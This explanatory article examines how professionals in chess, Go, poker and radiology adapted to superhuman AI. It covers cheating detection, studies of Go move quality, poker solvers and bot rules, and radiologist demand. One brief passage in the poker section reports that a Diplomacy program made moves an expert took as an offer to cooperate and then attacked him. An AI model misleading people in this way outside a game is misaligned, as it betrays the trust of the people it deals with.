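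A player needs very little help to cheat. Nakamura spent over an hour mainly choosing between two moves, and a single prearranged cough could have indicated the right one. In the tenth game in Geneva, a signal on move 25 meaning only "look harder here" might have been enough for Gukesh.

Statistical tests can't detect one such signal. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, developed a method that compares a player's moves with an engine's choices and measures how unusual the agreement is for someone with that rating. It works best against people who copy many moves. It can also implicate honest players. If a test flags results that an honest player would produce once in 10,000 tournaments, and honest players make 100,000 tournament entries a year, it will flag about ten of those entries.

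Someone therefore has to weigh the statistics against other evidence and take responsibility for a verdict that can end a career. Software already handles much of the arbiter's routine work online, where the server keeps time and rejects illegal moves. But searching a grandmaster's jacket or ruling that he cheated requires an authority that players accept, and they don't always accept it even from people. At the 2026 Candidates, Nakamura publicly attacked FIDE's anti-cheating arrangements, and another grandmaster, Hans Niemann, attacked him for doing so.

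### Freestyle chess

Legal preparation can also spoil a contest. Lichess reports that in one game at the Candidates, Nakamura used only about 14 minutes for his first 27 moves because he had worked the line out to a forced draw at home. He and Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa repeated moves and drew on move 33. The tournament's rules banned draw offers before move 41, but players could still draw by repeating the position.

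Freestyle chess, also called Chess960, limits opening preparation by shuffling the pieces on the back row. It shares only its name with the computer-assisted tournaments of 2005–2008. The organisers tell the players the arrangement shortly before the game. The two bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, which allows 4 × 4 = 16 placements. The queen can then go on any of the six free squares, and the knights on any of ten pairs of squares. The king goes between the rooks on the last three squares. That makes 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions, too many to prepare in depth.

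Carlsen gave up the classical title because he lacked the motivation for another long period of preparation and another match. He helped launch a professional series in this format. An engine plays these positions far better than he does, so the format needs the same ban on assistance, but it removes most of the opening work that seconds do.

### Who makes a living

Only the two players in the Geneva match can compete for its $2.5 million prize fund. Each receives $200,000 for every game he wins, so Sindarov had earned $400,000 from wins after ten games. The players share the rest of the fund under the match regulations.

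The audience and the number of amateurs are much larger. Shah's YouTube channel, ChessBase India, has over a million subscribers and close to a billion views. ChessBase sells software that can search six billion games from Lichess, a free website, and nearly all the players were unpaid. *Chess_db* (2026) notes that chess has become more popular despite the dominance of engines, and suggests that easy access to something close to objective truth motivates players. That is plausible, but streaming and online play grew at the same time and could also explain the increase.

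Chess is popular, but most strong players don't earn a salary from it. Rustam Kasimdzhanov, a former FIDE world champion who has worked for Viswanathan Anand and Caruana, told Hank for *Seconds in chess* (2021) that coaches and seconds can often make a better living than players. He was still among the hundred best players in the world at the time but seldom competed any more, because he found classical chess too strenuous and the pressure too great.

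## Go: professionals who learned from the machine

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A year later it beat Ke Jie of China 3–0. Its most famous move came in the second game against Lee. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) reprints the recollections of David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team. Players learn from an early age to play a move called a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played one on the fifth line, and some players thought the person placing its stones had made a mistake. They now consider the move reasonable.

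Professionals lost authority as well as games. Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods* reports that most holders of Korea's highest rank, ninth dan, which carries the traditional title Ip Shin, sincerely believed they could compete against God if given a handicap. Professionals used to work out new strategies by going over top players' games together. Now they study with engines, and Fanatical Futurist (2026) calls competing professionally without AI essentially impossible.

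### When the improvement came

Seeing AlphaGo's games did not help professionals much. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move they calculated

gap = (winning probability after the engine's move) − (winning probability after the human's move)

Leela Zero, an open-source engine, chose the alternative move and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. If the chance is 52% after the engine's move and 49% after the player's own, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points.

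The gap hardly changed in the 19 months after Lee's defeat. It narrowed markedly after Leela Zero came out in October 2017, but only in the first 50 moves of a game. Between moves 51 and 140, professionals played no better than before.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learn from an AI's reasoning, not just from its moves. AlphaGo had shown only its moves, but the new tools let a player try any alternative and see the engine's reply and the estimated chances of winning. "Reasoning" is a generous word for this, since a list of replies and percentages doesn't explain why a move is good. The players may instead have benefited because they could check their own games, or because they had had more time to absorb the new ideas.

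Better evidence that the engines themselves mattered comes from professionals doing military service, who couldn't use them and didn't improve over time. These players presumably also had less time for other practice, so the comparison isn't perfect.

### Seven decades of moves

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used another engine, KataGo, to assess 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It measured quality as 100% minus the gap, so a move as good as the engine's scores 100%. Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

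The study measured a game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence not already in its records, then subtracting that move's number from 60, the last move considered. A game whose first new sequence came at move 12 scores 48. Scores tend to fall as the records grow and more sequences become familiar, but they jumped after 2016.

For moves that were not novel in this sense, average quality rose by 0.60 percentage points. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so against an opponent who had not improved, the gain would add up to about 18 percentage points of winning probability.

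Novel moves improved more, by about 1.11 points. Before 2016 they were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, and afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse.

Players could have achieved this by memorising the engine's choices. Shin and colleagues tested that in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the records, but quality also rose between moves 21 and 50.
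- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's line. Those had improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games the engine played against itself, dated just before its arrival, so that copies of those moves would no longer count as new. The jump in novelty remained.

Memorisation is therefore not the whole explanation. Players can also learn general habits from an engine, such as when to invade a corner, and apply them in unfamiliar positions. This is still learning, but players who choose moves more like KataGo's will also score better when KataGo evaluates them. The bias is probably small, because KataGo is so much stronger than any human and, in the Korean data, winners also had smaller gaps than losers.

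Professionals' average move got better, but we can't infer from this how today's weakest professional would do against the champions of 2015. Karlsson, an essayist, wrote that after a few years the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest players before AI. He then added a correction, because he had mistaken the uncertainty around the average for the range of players.

### More complicated games since 2008

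Professionals also leave more of the board unsettled than they used to. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured this unsettledness, which they call tension, in tournament games from 1980 to 2026. They calculate it as follows.

1. KataGo estimates which player will end up owning each point on the board.
2. The program marks the connected groups of stones and the areas that neither side securely controls.
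3. It places a stone on a random empty point and checks how the ownership estimates change. It repeats this several times.
4. It links groups and areas whose estimates change together. Links are stronger at short distances.
5. It reduces the whole network to one number, the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths.

The number is high when one move can affect many parts of the board at once. For four groups with links of strength 1, the number is 1 if the groups form two separate pairs and 3 if each group is linked to all the others.

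Cerioli and colleagues divided 47 years of professional games into periods of mostly four years, with about 150 games in each, and summed the average tension over the first 200 moves for each period. Tension rose over the 47 years, and a linear trend explains 64% of the variation between periods (R² = 0.643). Professional games since 2016 are closer than earlier ones to Leela Zero's games, which have slightly higher tension still.

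AlphaGo can't have started this. Tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began rising faster after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its old level. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the rise began around the time of early search programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to copy them. Tougher international competition or a change in which players and tournaments supplied the games could also have caused the rise. AlphaGo may have sped up a change already under way, but the trend alone doesn't show how much it added.

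Higher tension doesn't mean better play either. Beginners' games have the most tension, because beginners fight at close quarters and leave weak stones everywhere, and tension falls as amateurs rise in rank. Cerioli and colleagues argue from this that general improvement can't explain the rise in tension among professionals. But they also say that tension has different sources in professional and amateur games, which weakens the argument.

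Their data on mistakes fit the earlier finding that professionals learned mainly openings. While the result was still in doubt, 4.4% of professionals' moves since 2016 were errors that lost at least three points of territory, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of engines. Professionals made almost no such errors in the first 40 moves. As in chess, players can prepare the opening with an engine but have to play the rest without one. The error rate was 5–10% in the middle of the game and approached 15% near move 180, when players are tired and often short of time.

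### Fewer ways to play a corner

Go players start most games in the corners, where they follow standard sequences called joseki that give both sides a fair result. Players refined these sequences over many centuries. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied joseki in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, treating the first eight alternating moves in a corner as one pattern.

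Players quickly stopped using their old favourite patterns after the first strong public engine came out in February 2017. A pattern they had almost never used became the most popular and soon made up 18.7% of play. The four most common patterns had together made up 8–13% of play for 15 years, but the share of the top four then rose to as much as 37%.

Another measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, sums the squared shares of all patterns. It rose from about 0.005, the value for 200 equally popular patterns, to about 0.05, the value for 20.

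This is compatible with the finding that play became more novel, because the two studies measure different things. Shin and colleagues looked at the order of moves on the whole board, and two players can combine four very common corner patterns in an order nobody has used. The corner patterns of 2017 were also new when players first adopted them. New patterns can reduce the variety in common use if everyone adopts the same ones.

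The best players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those begun by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that because engines provide moves without explanations, it takes a very strong player to understand a new pattern and know how to continue. Top players also face opponents who are more likely to punish an inferior choice, which would push them towards the same few patterns even if everyone understood the engine equally well.

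Go openings went in and out of fashion long before engines existed. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) describes how a new opening can become standard if it does well, or disappear once somebody finds an effective answer. According to Cerioli and colleagues, his results show professional openings changing fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilising. Players can now look for an answer at home with an engine before anyone has tried the opening in a tournament, so fewer doubtful ideas are likely to become fashionable.

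### Taste and Lee Sedol's retirement

In the opening, Go professionals now rely on engines for much of what they once decided by taste, as chess players did before them. Most follow the engine's winning probabilities when they choose a corner sequence.

Much of the old taste was sound. Silver recalls that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned only by playing itself, rediscovered the joseki (standard corner sequences) that humans used. It later replaced some of them with new ones, which professionals then studied.

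Players keep more freedom later in the game. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare for. A player can also choose between moves the engine rates about equally, based on which positions he likes or his opponent dislikes. But this freedom is a narrower kind of authority than telling students what good Go looks like.

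Just after his 2016 match against AlphaGo, Lee Sedol sounded ready to learn. Shin and colleagues quote him as saying, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." But in November 2019 he retired at 36, telling the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. He had learned Go as an art, and he has compared playing in the age of engines to copying from an answer key.

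The first complaint is about rank, and a chess player could have made it any time since Deep Blue. The second is that the engine spoiled the game itself, because finding a beautiful move means less when a program has already listed it. Lee is not hostile to the technology, however. In *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), a post on Google's blog, he wrote that players around the world had used AlphaGo to look for new moves and ideas. Google DeepMind (2026) lists him as an adjunct professor at UNIST, a South Korean university.

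Fan Hui, the European champion, lost to AlphaGo before Lee did, and his play improved afterwards. Scientific American treats him as an early example of the improvement that the study of 5.8 million moves later found among professionals generally.

### Teachers, cheats and prize money

Engines have made elite training easier to get. Shin, Kim and Kim point out that high-ranked players once had an advantage because they could discuss the latest strategies with each other. Now players of every rank, including the world's best, can study with a program stronger than any human. It is less clear who gains most, because the top players changed their openings more, but that doesn't prove that their results improved more.

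Human teachers still have a role in explaining moves, because a student who copies an engine's opening may not know how to respond when the opponent departs from it. It is unknown whether this role keeps as many teachers in work as before, or how engines have affected the number of players and spectators in Korea, China and Japan.

Leading professionals still earn more than $100,000 in prize money, according to Choi and colleagues. As in chess, that income depends on keeping engines out of the contest. In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional used an engine in an online tournament with $175,000 in prize money, and she confessed two months later. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 percentage points in that game and 2.35 in her other 51 games. Shin, Kim and Kim present this as a way to detect cheating, although they already knew which game to look for.

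### A two-stone head start

Go players can make an uneven game competitive by giving the weaker player extra stones at the start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first and won the other two. His win in the second game was the first by any professional against KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026).

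Two stones are worth about 17 points of territory. The time limits also favoured Shin Jin-seo, who had five hours per game plus 30-second extra periods. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

The result shows the gap more concretely than chess ratings can. With two stones and much more time, the best human can beat a leading engine, at least over three games. Few people had expected this. KataGo had dominated its earlier two-stone games against professionals, but most of those were casual, and Lantz notes in *go lives* that nobody had played such a match seriously for substantial prize money before.

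Shin Jin-seo won by avoiding fights. In the second game he chose a long, well-known corner sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He said afterwards that the pressure grew in the middle of the game and that at one point he thought he was losing. 羊城晚报 describes a difficulty that doesn't arise between humans. When an engine starts a fight or ignores a weak group, its opponent assumes it has already found an answer, and this affects his nerves and his strategy.

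He received a car and 250 million won, including game fees, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The contest the sponsors paid for would have been pointless if another engine had played in his place.

Superhuman Go programs have had blind spots that people could exploit. A person who would lose an ordinary game to such a program may therefore still be useful as a tester, especially if another program helps find the weakness, as in a case described in ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions*.

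## Poker: judgment about opponents when the equilibrium is known

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but poker players hold cards that their opponents can't see. Chance decides which cards come next, and there is money on every hand. In no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up in stages, with a round of betting at each stage. A player who faces a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. The best hand wins if at least two players stay to the end, but a player with a bad hand can win by betting until everyone else folds.

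In poker, the value of a bet depends on how often the player makes the same bet with other cards. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, give the example of bluffing, which every competitive strategy needs but which fails if a player always does it. A poker program therefore has to plan for a whole range, meaning all the hands a player could hold at that point, whereas a chess engine can look for the best move in a position.

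### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built the two programs that beat leading professionals. Libratus played the two-player game in January 2017. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, played the six-player game. The table gives the programs' results in big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

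| Program | Opponents | Hands | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (2017) | Four specialists, one against one | 120,000 | 14.7 |
| Pluribus (2019) | Five professionals at one table | 10,000 | 4.8 |
| Pluribus (2019) | One professional and five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 3.2 |

For comparison, *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's win rate at around 5, though professionals achieve that against weaker opponents than these.

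The rates for Pluribus include a correction for luck. *Playing the Player* (2025) points out that without it, Pluribus lost chips to the five professionals. This is weaker evidence against the program than it sounds. The corrected rate of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands has a standard error of 2.5. According to Provost and colleagues, the correction makes results about three times less variable, so the uncorrected standard error would be about 7.5. With an error that large, a player whose true rate is 4.8 would lose chips over 10,000 hands about a quarter of the time.

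Researchers can't apply this correction to human players, and Brown and Sandholm could not establish any individual professional's win rate in the experiment. That is one reason claims about which human skills pay in poker rest mostly on testimony.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

Both programs were designed to play well against anyone, without looking for a particular opponent's weaknesses. Their play was based on a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each option equally likely.

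In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, provided the players take turns in any favourable position. An equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee this with three or more players, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength had to come from its results in play.

A solver is a program that computes a strategy close to equilibrium for a given situation. The usual method works as follows.

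1. The program plays against itself, at first at random.
2. After each simulated hand, it goes back over one player's decisions and works out how much more or less each alternative would have won.
3. It adds these differences to a running total for each action, called regret.
4. In later hands, it chooses actions with higher regret more often.

In two-player games, the average of all the strategies used during training approaches an equilibrium. Computing Pluribus's basic strategy took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at 2019 prices.

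### A bluff worked out

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, all the cards are out, and one player bets 100. To keep things simple, his hand is either sure to win or sure to lose if his opponent calls.

The opponent must pay 100 for the chance to win 200, the pot plus the bet. If b is the share of bets that are bluffs, then

average gain from calling = b × 200 − (1 − b) × 100

This is zero when b is 1/3. The opponent needs to win one call in three to break even, so a third of the bettor's range should be bluffs. The opponent could profit by always calling if the bettor bluffed more than that, or by always folding if the bettor bluffed less.

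A bluff wins the pot of 100 if the opponent folds and loses the bet of 100 if he calls. If f is the probability that he folds, then

average gain from a bluff = f × 100 − (1 − f) × 100

This is zero when f is 1/2, so the opponent should defend half the time.

Suppose this opponent folds 60% of the time. Each pure bluff then earns an average of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 chips. But a bettor who keeps to the equilibrium gains nothing from the mistake, because winning hands earn 200 chips when the opponent calls and only 100 when the opponent folds, so their average falls from 150 to 140. With two winning hands for every bluff, the average over all bets is (150 + 150 + 0) / 3 = 100 against correct play and (140 + 140 + 20) / 3 = 100 against this opponent.

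To profit, he has to bluff more often than he would at equilibrium. Suppose he would reach this point with 20 winning hands and 20 hopeless ones. At equilibrium, he bluffs with ten of the hopeless hands. If he also bets the other ten, those ten earn 200 chips in total. If the opponent notices and starts to call every time, the same ten hands lose 1,000.

The profit comes from knowing the opponent's mistake, which is hard to learn. After 100 similar bets, the observed folding rate still has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so 100 bets are barely enough to tell 60% from 50%. A player may see only a handful of such decisions from one opponent in a whole tournament and has to guess the rest from what kind of player the opponent seems to be.

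Provost and colleagues call this a frequency mistake, where a player uses the right actions in the wrong proportions. Other mistakes, such as calling with a hand that should always fold, lose money even against an equilibrium player who does not adjust to them. Poker players have many chances to make this second kind of mistake, which is how Libratus could win so much while doing almost nothing to exploit its opponents.

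### What solvers took over

Players now get their baseline strategy from solvers. The training company GTO Wizard (GTO stands for "game theory optimal") has an AI that computes near-equilibrium strategies in real time for two or more players, across different chip counts and tournament formats. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, a former computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) compares the shift towards studying with solvers to what happened in Go and chess.

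Players gave up some of their old tastes. Before 2017, experts usually bet no more than about the size of the pot, and they associated much larger bets, called overbets, with bad players. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Brown recalls that Libratus sometimes bet many times the pot, and that its opponents said they would start doing this more. He adds that professionals now all train with bots. This is the developer's own account, but few players would dispute the general point. Pluribus's play matched other conventional advice, such as not entering a pot by just calling the big blind.

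A player still has to carry out the strategy from memory. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that players spend months learning which starting hands to play. Later rounds have far too many situations to memorise, so experts group them and learn a principle for each group.

Li and colleagues measured how much such principles help a language model. Experienced players wrote guidance for about 60 betting sequences and 23 classes of hand, and a program showed the model only the parts that applied to the current decision. Playing against GTO Wizard's AI, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands without the guidance and 5.7 with it. The improvement is larger than a strong professional's usual win rate. The models could already explain the concepts, but often applied the wrong one or misread their cards. People presumably fail in different ways, but they too can know the theory and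 not use it at the table.

### What players kept

A professional's choice of opponents matters more when everyone can study the same baseline. Equally good players break even on average, and lose money once the organiser takes a fee. The main event of the World Series of Poker, an annual series in Las Vegas, costs $10,000 to enter. In 2026 it had 9,208 entries and a prize pool of $85,634,400, according to PokerNews' *WSOP Main Event Payouts Announced* (2026). That is $9,300 per entry, so the average entrant lost $700. A professional can expect to profit only if enough opponents play worse than he does.

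A player also has to notice his opponents' mistakes. The professionals who faced Pluribus could track each opponent's habits from day to day because aliases were fixed, but the program's steady results suggest that they found no weakness to exploit. Reading opponents should still help a player win more money against people, who are far less balanced than Pluribus, but how much more is unknown.

Players also have to decide under stress. Brown remembers experts sitting for five minutes with the second-best possible hand after Libratus had bet everything into a small pot. The 2026 main event came down to a similar decision. Lucas Jumalon and Lauri Saaskilahti were the last two players, with almost equal chips and $10 million for the winner. Jumalon made a series of overbets, and Saaskilahti called with a weak hand because he suspected a bluff. He was wrong, and Jumalon went on to win the title.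 In *Was Saaskilahti's Monster Main Event Hero Call GTO Wizard Approved?*, Robinson (2026) analyzed the hand with a solver, which Saaskilahti couldn't do at the table.

### Can machines learn to read opponents?

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm wrote that, except in small games, existing methods for spotting an opponent's mistakes needed too many hands to compete with humans, although machines might be expected to do well at what is a statistical problem. They also warned that a program that departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent can be exploited in turn.

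The tools have improved since. *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* (Pitt, 2026) describes a feature called nodelocking for pot-limit Omaha, a related game. The user enters the mistakes he thinks an opponent makes, and the solver calculates how to exploit them. In the example above, he would enter the 60% folding rate and the solver would recommend bluffing more. Users can also train against profiles of different kinds of player. The person still supplies the estimate, but a program with records of thousands of the opponent's hands could make a better one. *Playing the Player* proposes an AI that adapts to its opponents in this way, and argues that equilibrium play is mainly a defence.

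Programs can also influence people. Dharna and colleagues report an example from a version of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, in which the players can't talk. A program called Diplodocus made several moves that served no tactical purpose, and the expert Markus Zijlstra took them as an offer to cooperate. He left himself slightly exposed, and the program attacked him.

Human players may keep an edge at a live table, where they see few hands from each opponent but can watch his face and listen to him talk. No one has measured how large that edge is, and cameras could record the same signals, so it would be unwise to count on reading opponents as a permanent human skill. Rules that keep machines out of the game protect players better, though they are easier to enforce in some places than in others.

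### Online and live tables

An online player may face a bot, or a person who consults a solver during the hand, a practice players call real-time assistance. Poker sites forbid both. They can't see a player's second screen, but they can look for suspicious patterns in his decisions and timing, as chess sites do. Outsiders can't easily tell how common such cheating is.

Building a strong bot has become easier. Pluribus ran on just two processors and played about twice as fast as professionals, but Brown and Sandholm withheld its code because people play poker for money. Li and colleagues have published their code, and anyone with access to a leading language model can use it. Bots built on language models may still be too slow. When Provost and colleagues tested language models without expert guidance, the best one, GPT-5.3, took more than five minutes and cost about 21 cents per hand. It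 also lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard's AI. Faster models would remove the delay, and expert guidance already reduces the losses.

Staff at a live table can see the players and take away their phones, but the World Series allowed much outside help until recently. In 2024 Jonathan Tamayo won the main event after consulting friends between hands. One of them had a laptop and appeared in photographs to be running poker software. This broke no rule at the time, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *WSOP makes rule changes following last year’s Main Event controversy*. Organisers had thought such help fair because everyone had access to the same tools.

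For 2025, the World Series of Poker banned charts, apps, AI and any other electronic assistance in the tournament room that could give one player an advantage over another. Spectators may not coach players in person or by message. Jack Effel, who runs the series, compared it to a test taken without notes. Players may still study with a solver beforehand for as long as they like.

The ban has gaps, which Scott Burnham, a retired law professor, describes in Card Player's *What's The Rule On Electronic Devices At The Poker Table?*. Players who have folded may send texts from the table, though not to anyone else playing at it. Players may use the organiser's sports-betting app even during a hand. Burnham thinks a ban on solvers alone is almost impossible to monitor, since officials can't easily tell what someone is doing on a phone. Card Player also points out that it is hard to know what spectators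 tell players at the rail. Officials have more control at the final three tables, where players must give up even their music players and headphones.

Live poker still draws large fields even though players have solvers. Sofen (2026), in *WSOP Main Event Registration Closes; How Big Did it Get?*, puts typical attendance at 6,500 to 8,000 players between 2006 and 2022. Attendance reached a record 10,112 in 2024, then fell to 9,735 in 2025 and 9,208 in 2026, still the fourth-largest field in the event's history. These totals don't show whether solvers attracted players or put them off, since travel costs, marketing and the economy also affect attendance. Most entrants were paying for something other than a likely profit, since only 1,382, or 15%, won any money back in 2026.

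## Radiology: why demand for radiologists grew as machines learned to read scans

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do their work better within five years, or ten at most. Radiologists did look easy to replace. They work from digital images, and a patient wants the right diagnosis whoever makes it, so radiologists lack the protection that chess and poker players get from the rules of their games.

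The ten years in Hinton's prediction ended in 2026, and American hospitals can't find enough radiologists. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of radiologists has grown by about 10% since the prediction. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis. That narrower claim was premature but not foolish. CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

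### Jobs, pay and vacancies

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* projects that the number of radiologist jobs in the United States will grow from 28,200 in 2024 to 29,000 in 2034, an increase the Bureau rounds to 3%. Growth rates of 2.7% and 5% are also in circulation for the same period. The 2.7% is presumably the Bureau's projection before rounding. The 5% does not match the Bureau's projections for radiologists, physicians as a group or all occupations, which are all 3%.

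This projection provides little information about AI. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), which cover the decade to 2035, the Bureau assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster.

Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* gives a higher count of 38,306 practising radiologists in 2022, 12% more than in 2010. The number per 100,000 people barely increased, from 11.1 to 11.5.

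Pay figures also depend on what they include. The Bureau's average for May 2024 is $359,820, but that covers only wages, and many radiologists also receive a share of their practice's profits. This probably explains why other estimates are much higher. Works in Progress gives an average of $520,000 for 2025, 48% more than in 2015, and Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Medscape study that gives $571,000 for the same year.

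In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Hospitals are also training more radiologists. Radiology Business counts 1,449 residency places in 2025, a third more than in 2010. Works in Progress counts 1,208, which was still a record.

The shortage makes patients wait longer for results. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* reports that turnaround times for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, rose by 177% between 2014 and 2024, with nearly all of the increase after 2021. High pay and long waits show that demand exceeds supply, but not that AI raised demand, because an ageing population, wider insurance coverage and a limited number of training places would produce the same figures.

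### Why good test scores replaced so few readers

In her Works in Progress article, Deena Mousa gives several reasons why radiologists kept their jobs. One is that most models detect a single finding in a single kind of image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 radiology models, but a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's scans. About 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans.

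When a model moves to a new hospital, its performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points, partly because hospitals use different equipment and record data differently. Developers often don't find this out before approval. Among models with a reported number of test sites in 2024, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Training sets also tend to leave out blurred, dark or ambiguous images, so models are trained on the cases that doctors already find easy. One radiologist told Mousa that one model labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image.

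American breast clinics had already learned that software can do well in tests without helping in practice. The FDA approved early software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and Medicare later paid radiologists $7 extra per mammogram for using it. By 2010 they used it on about 74% of mammograms. Yet in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. The software was primitive by today's standards, so its failure is weak evidence that newer tools will fail, but it shows why they should be tested in real clinics.

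Mousa was describing the tools of 2025. A general model that could read any scan would remove the first of her obstacles, and language models already help with the writing. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that his company's software saves radiologists close to an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions of their reports, though he has an interest in promoting it. At Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, the median time to report a chest CT fell 14.6%, from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes, after the hospital introduced a tool for assessing lung nodules, according to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*. The study compared the year before the tool was introduced with the year after, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

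Some radiologists find that AI software slows them down. The head of a Michigan practice, who calls himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One that AI adds work because he has to check its false positives and hallucinations (*AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated*, 2026). In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, only 46% of radiologists said AI's accuracy met their expectations.

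### What faster reading does to capacity

Mousa's last reason is radiologists' other work, such as advising doctors and teaching. How much it protects them depends on how they divide their time. If s is the share of a radiologist's time that goes on reading, and AI cuts reading time by a fraction r, then

time per scan = 1 − s × r

capacity = 1 / (1 − s × r)

where both start at 1. Suppose, for illustration, that reading takes 40% of the time and AI halves it. Time per scan falls to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, a drop of 20%, and the same radiologists can handle 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many scans. This assumes that their other work grows in step with the number of scans.

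A 25% rise in capacity is about as large as the recent growth in scans. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* describes a study of 46 million examinations at about 170 American sites, where the number of scans grew by roughly 31% between 2018 and early 2024. If AI had raised capacity by 25%, as in the example, the sites would still have needed 1.31 / 1.25 = 1.05 times as many radiologists, or 5% more. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing the same journal, gives growth of 25% up to early 2025, in which case they would have needed no more radiologists.

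The 40% is also open to dispute. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which reading took only 36% of radiologists' time. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) puts the time spent performing and interpreting studies at 67%. That category is broader because it includes procedures, and the figure rests on just two small studies, one of which followed a single trainee specialist. But Chang used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, which can't have left him much time for other work. The table shows how much the choice of share matters if AI halves the time it covers.

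| Share of time spent reading | Time per scan afterwards | Rise in capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (Works in Progress) | 82% | 22% |
| 40% (the example) | 80% | 25% |
| 67% (Langlotz) | 67% | 50% |

In the study of 170 sites, the average radiologist read 49.1 scans a day in 2018 and 49.4 in early 2024, while the number of radiologists at those sites grew by nearly 24%. Because a chest X-ray and a CT scan each count as one scan, a shift towards more complicated scans could hide some gain in speed. Still, with the daily count almost unchanged, it is hard to argue that AI created the extra demand by making reading cheaper.

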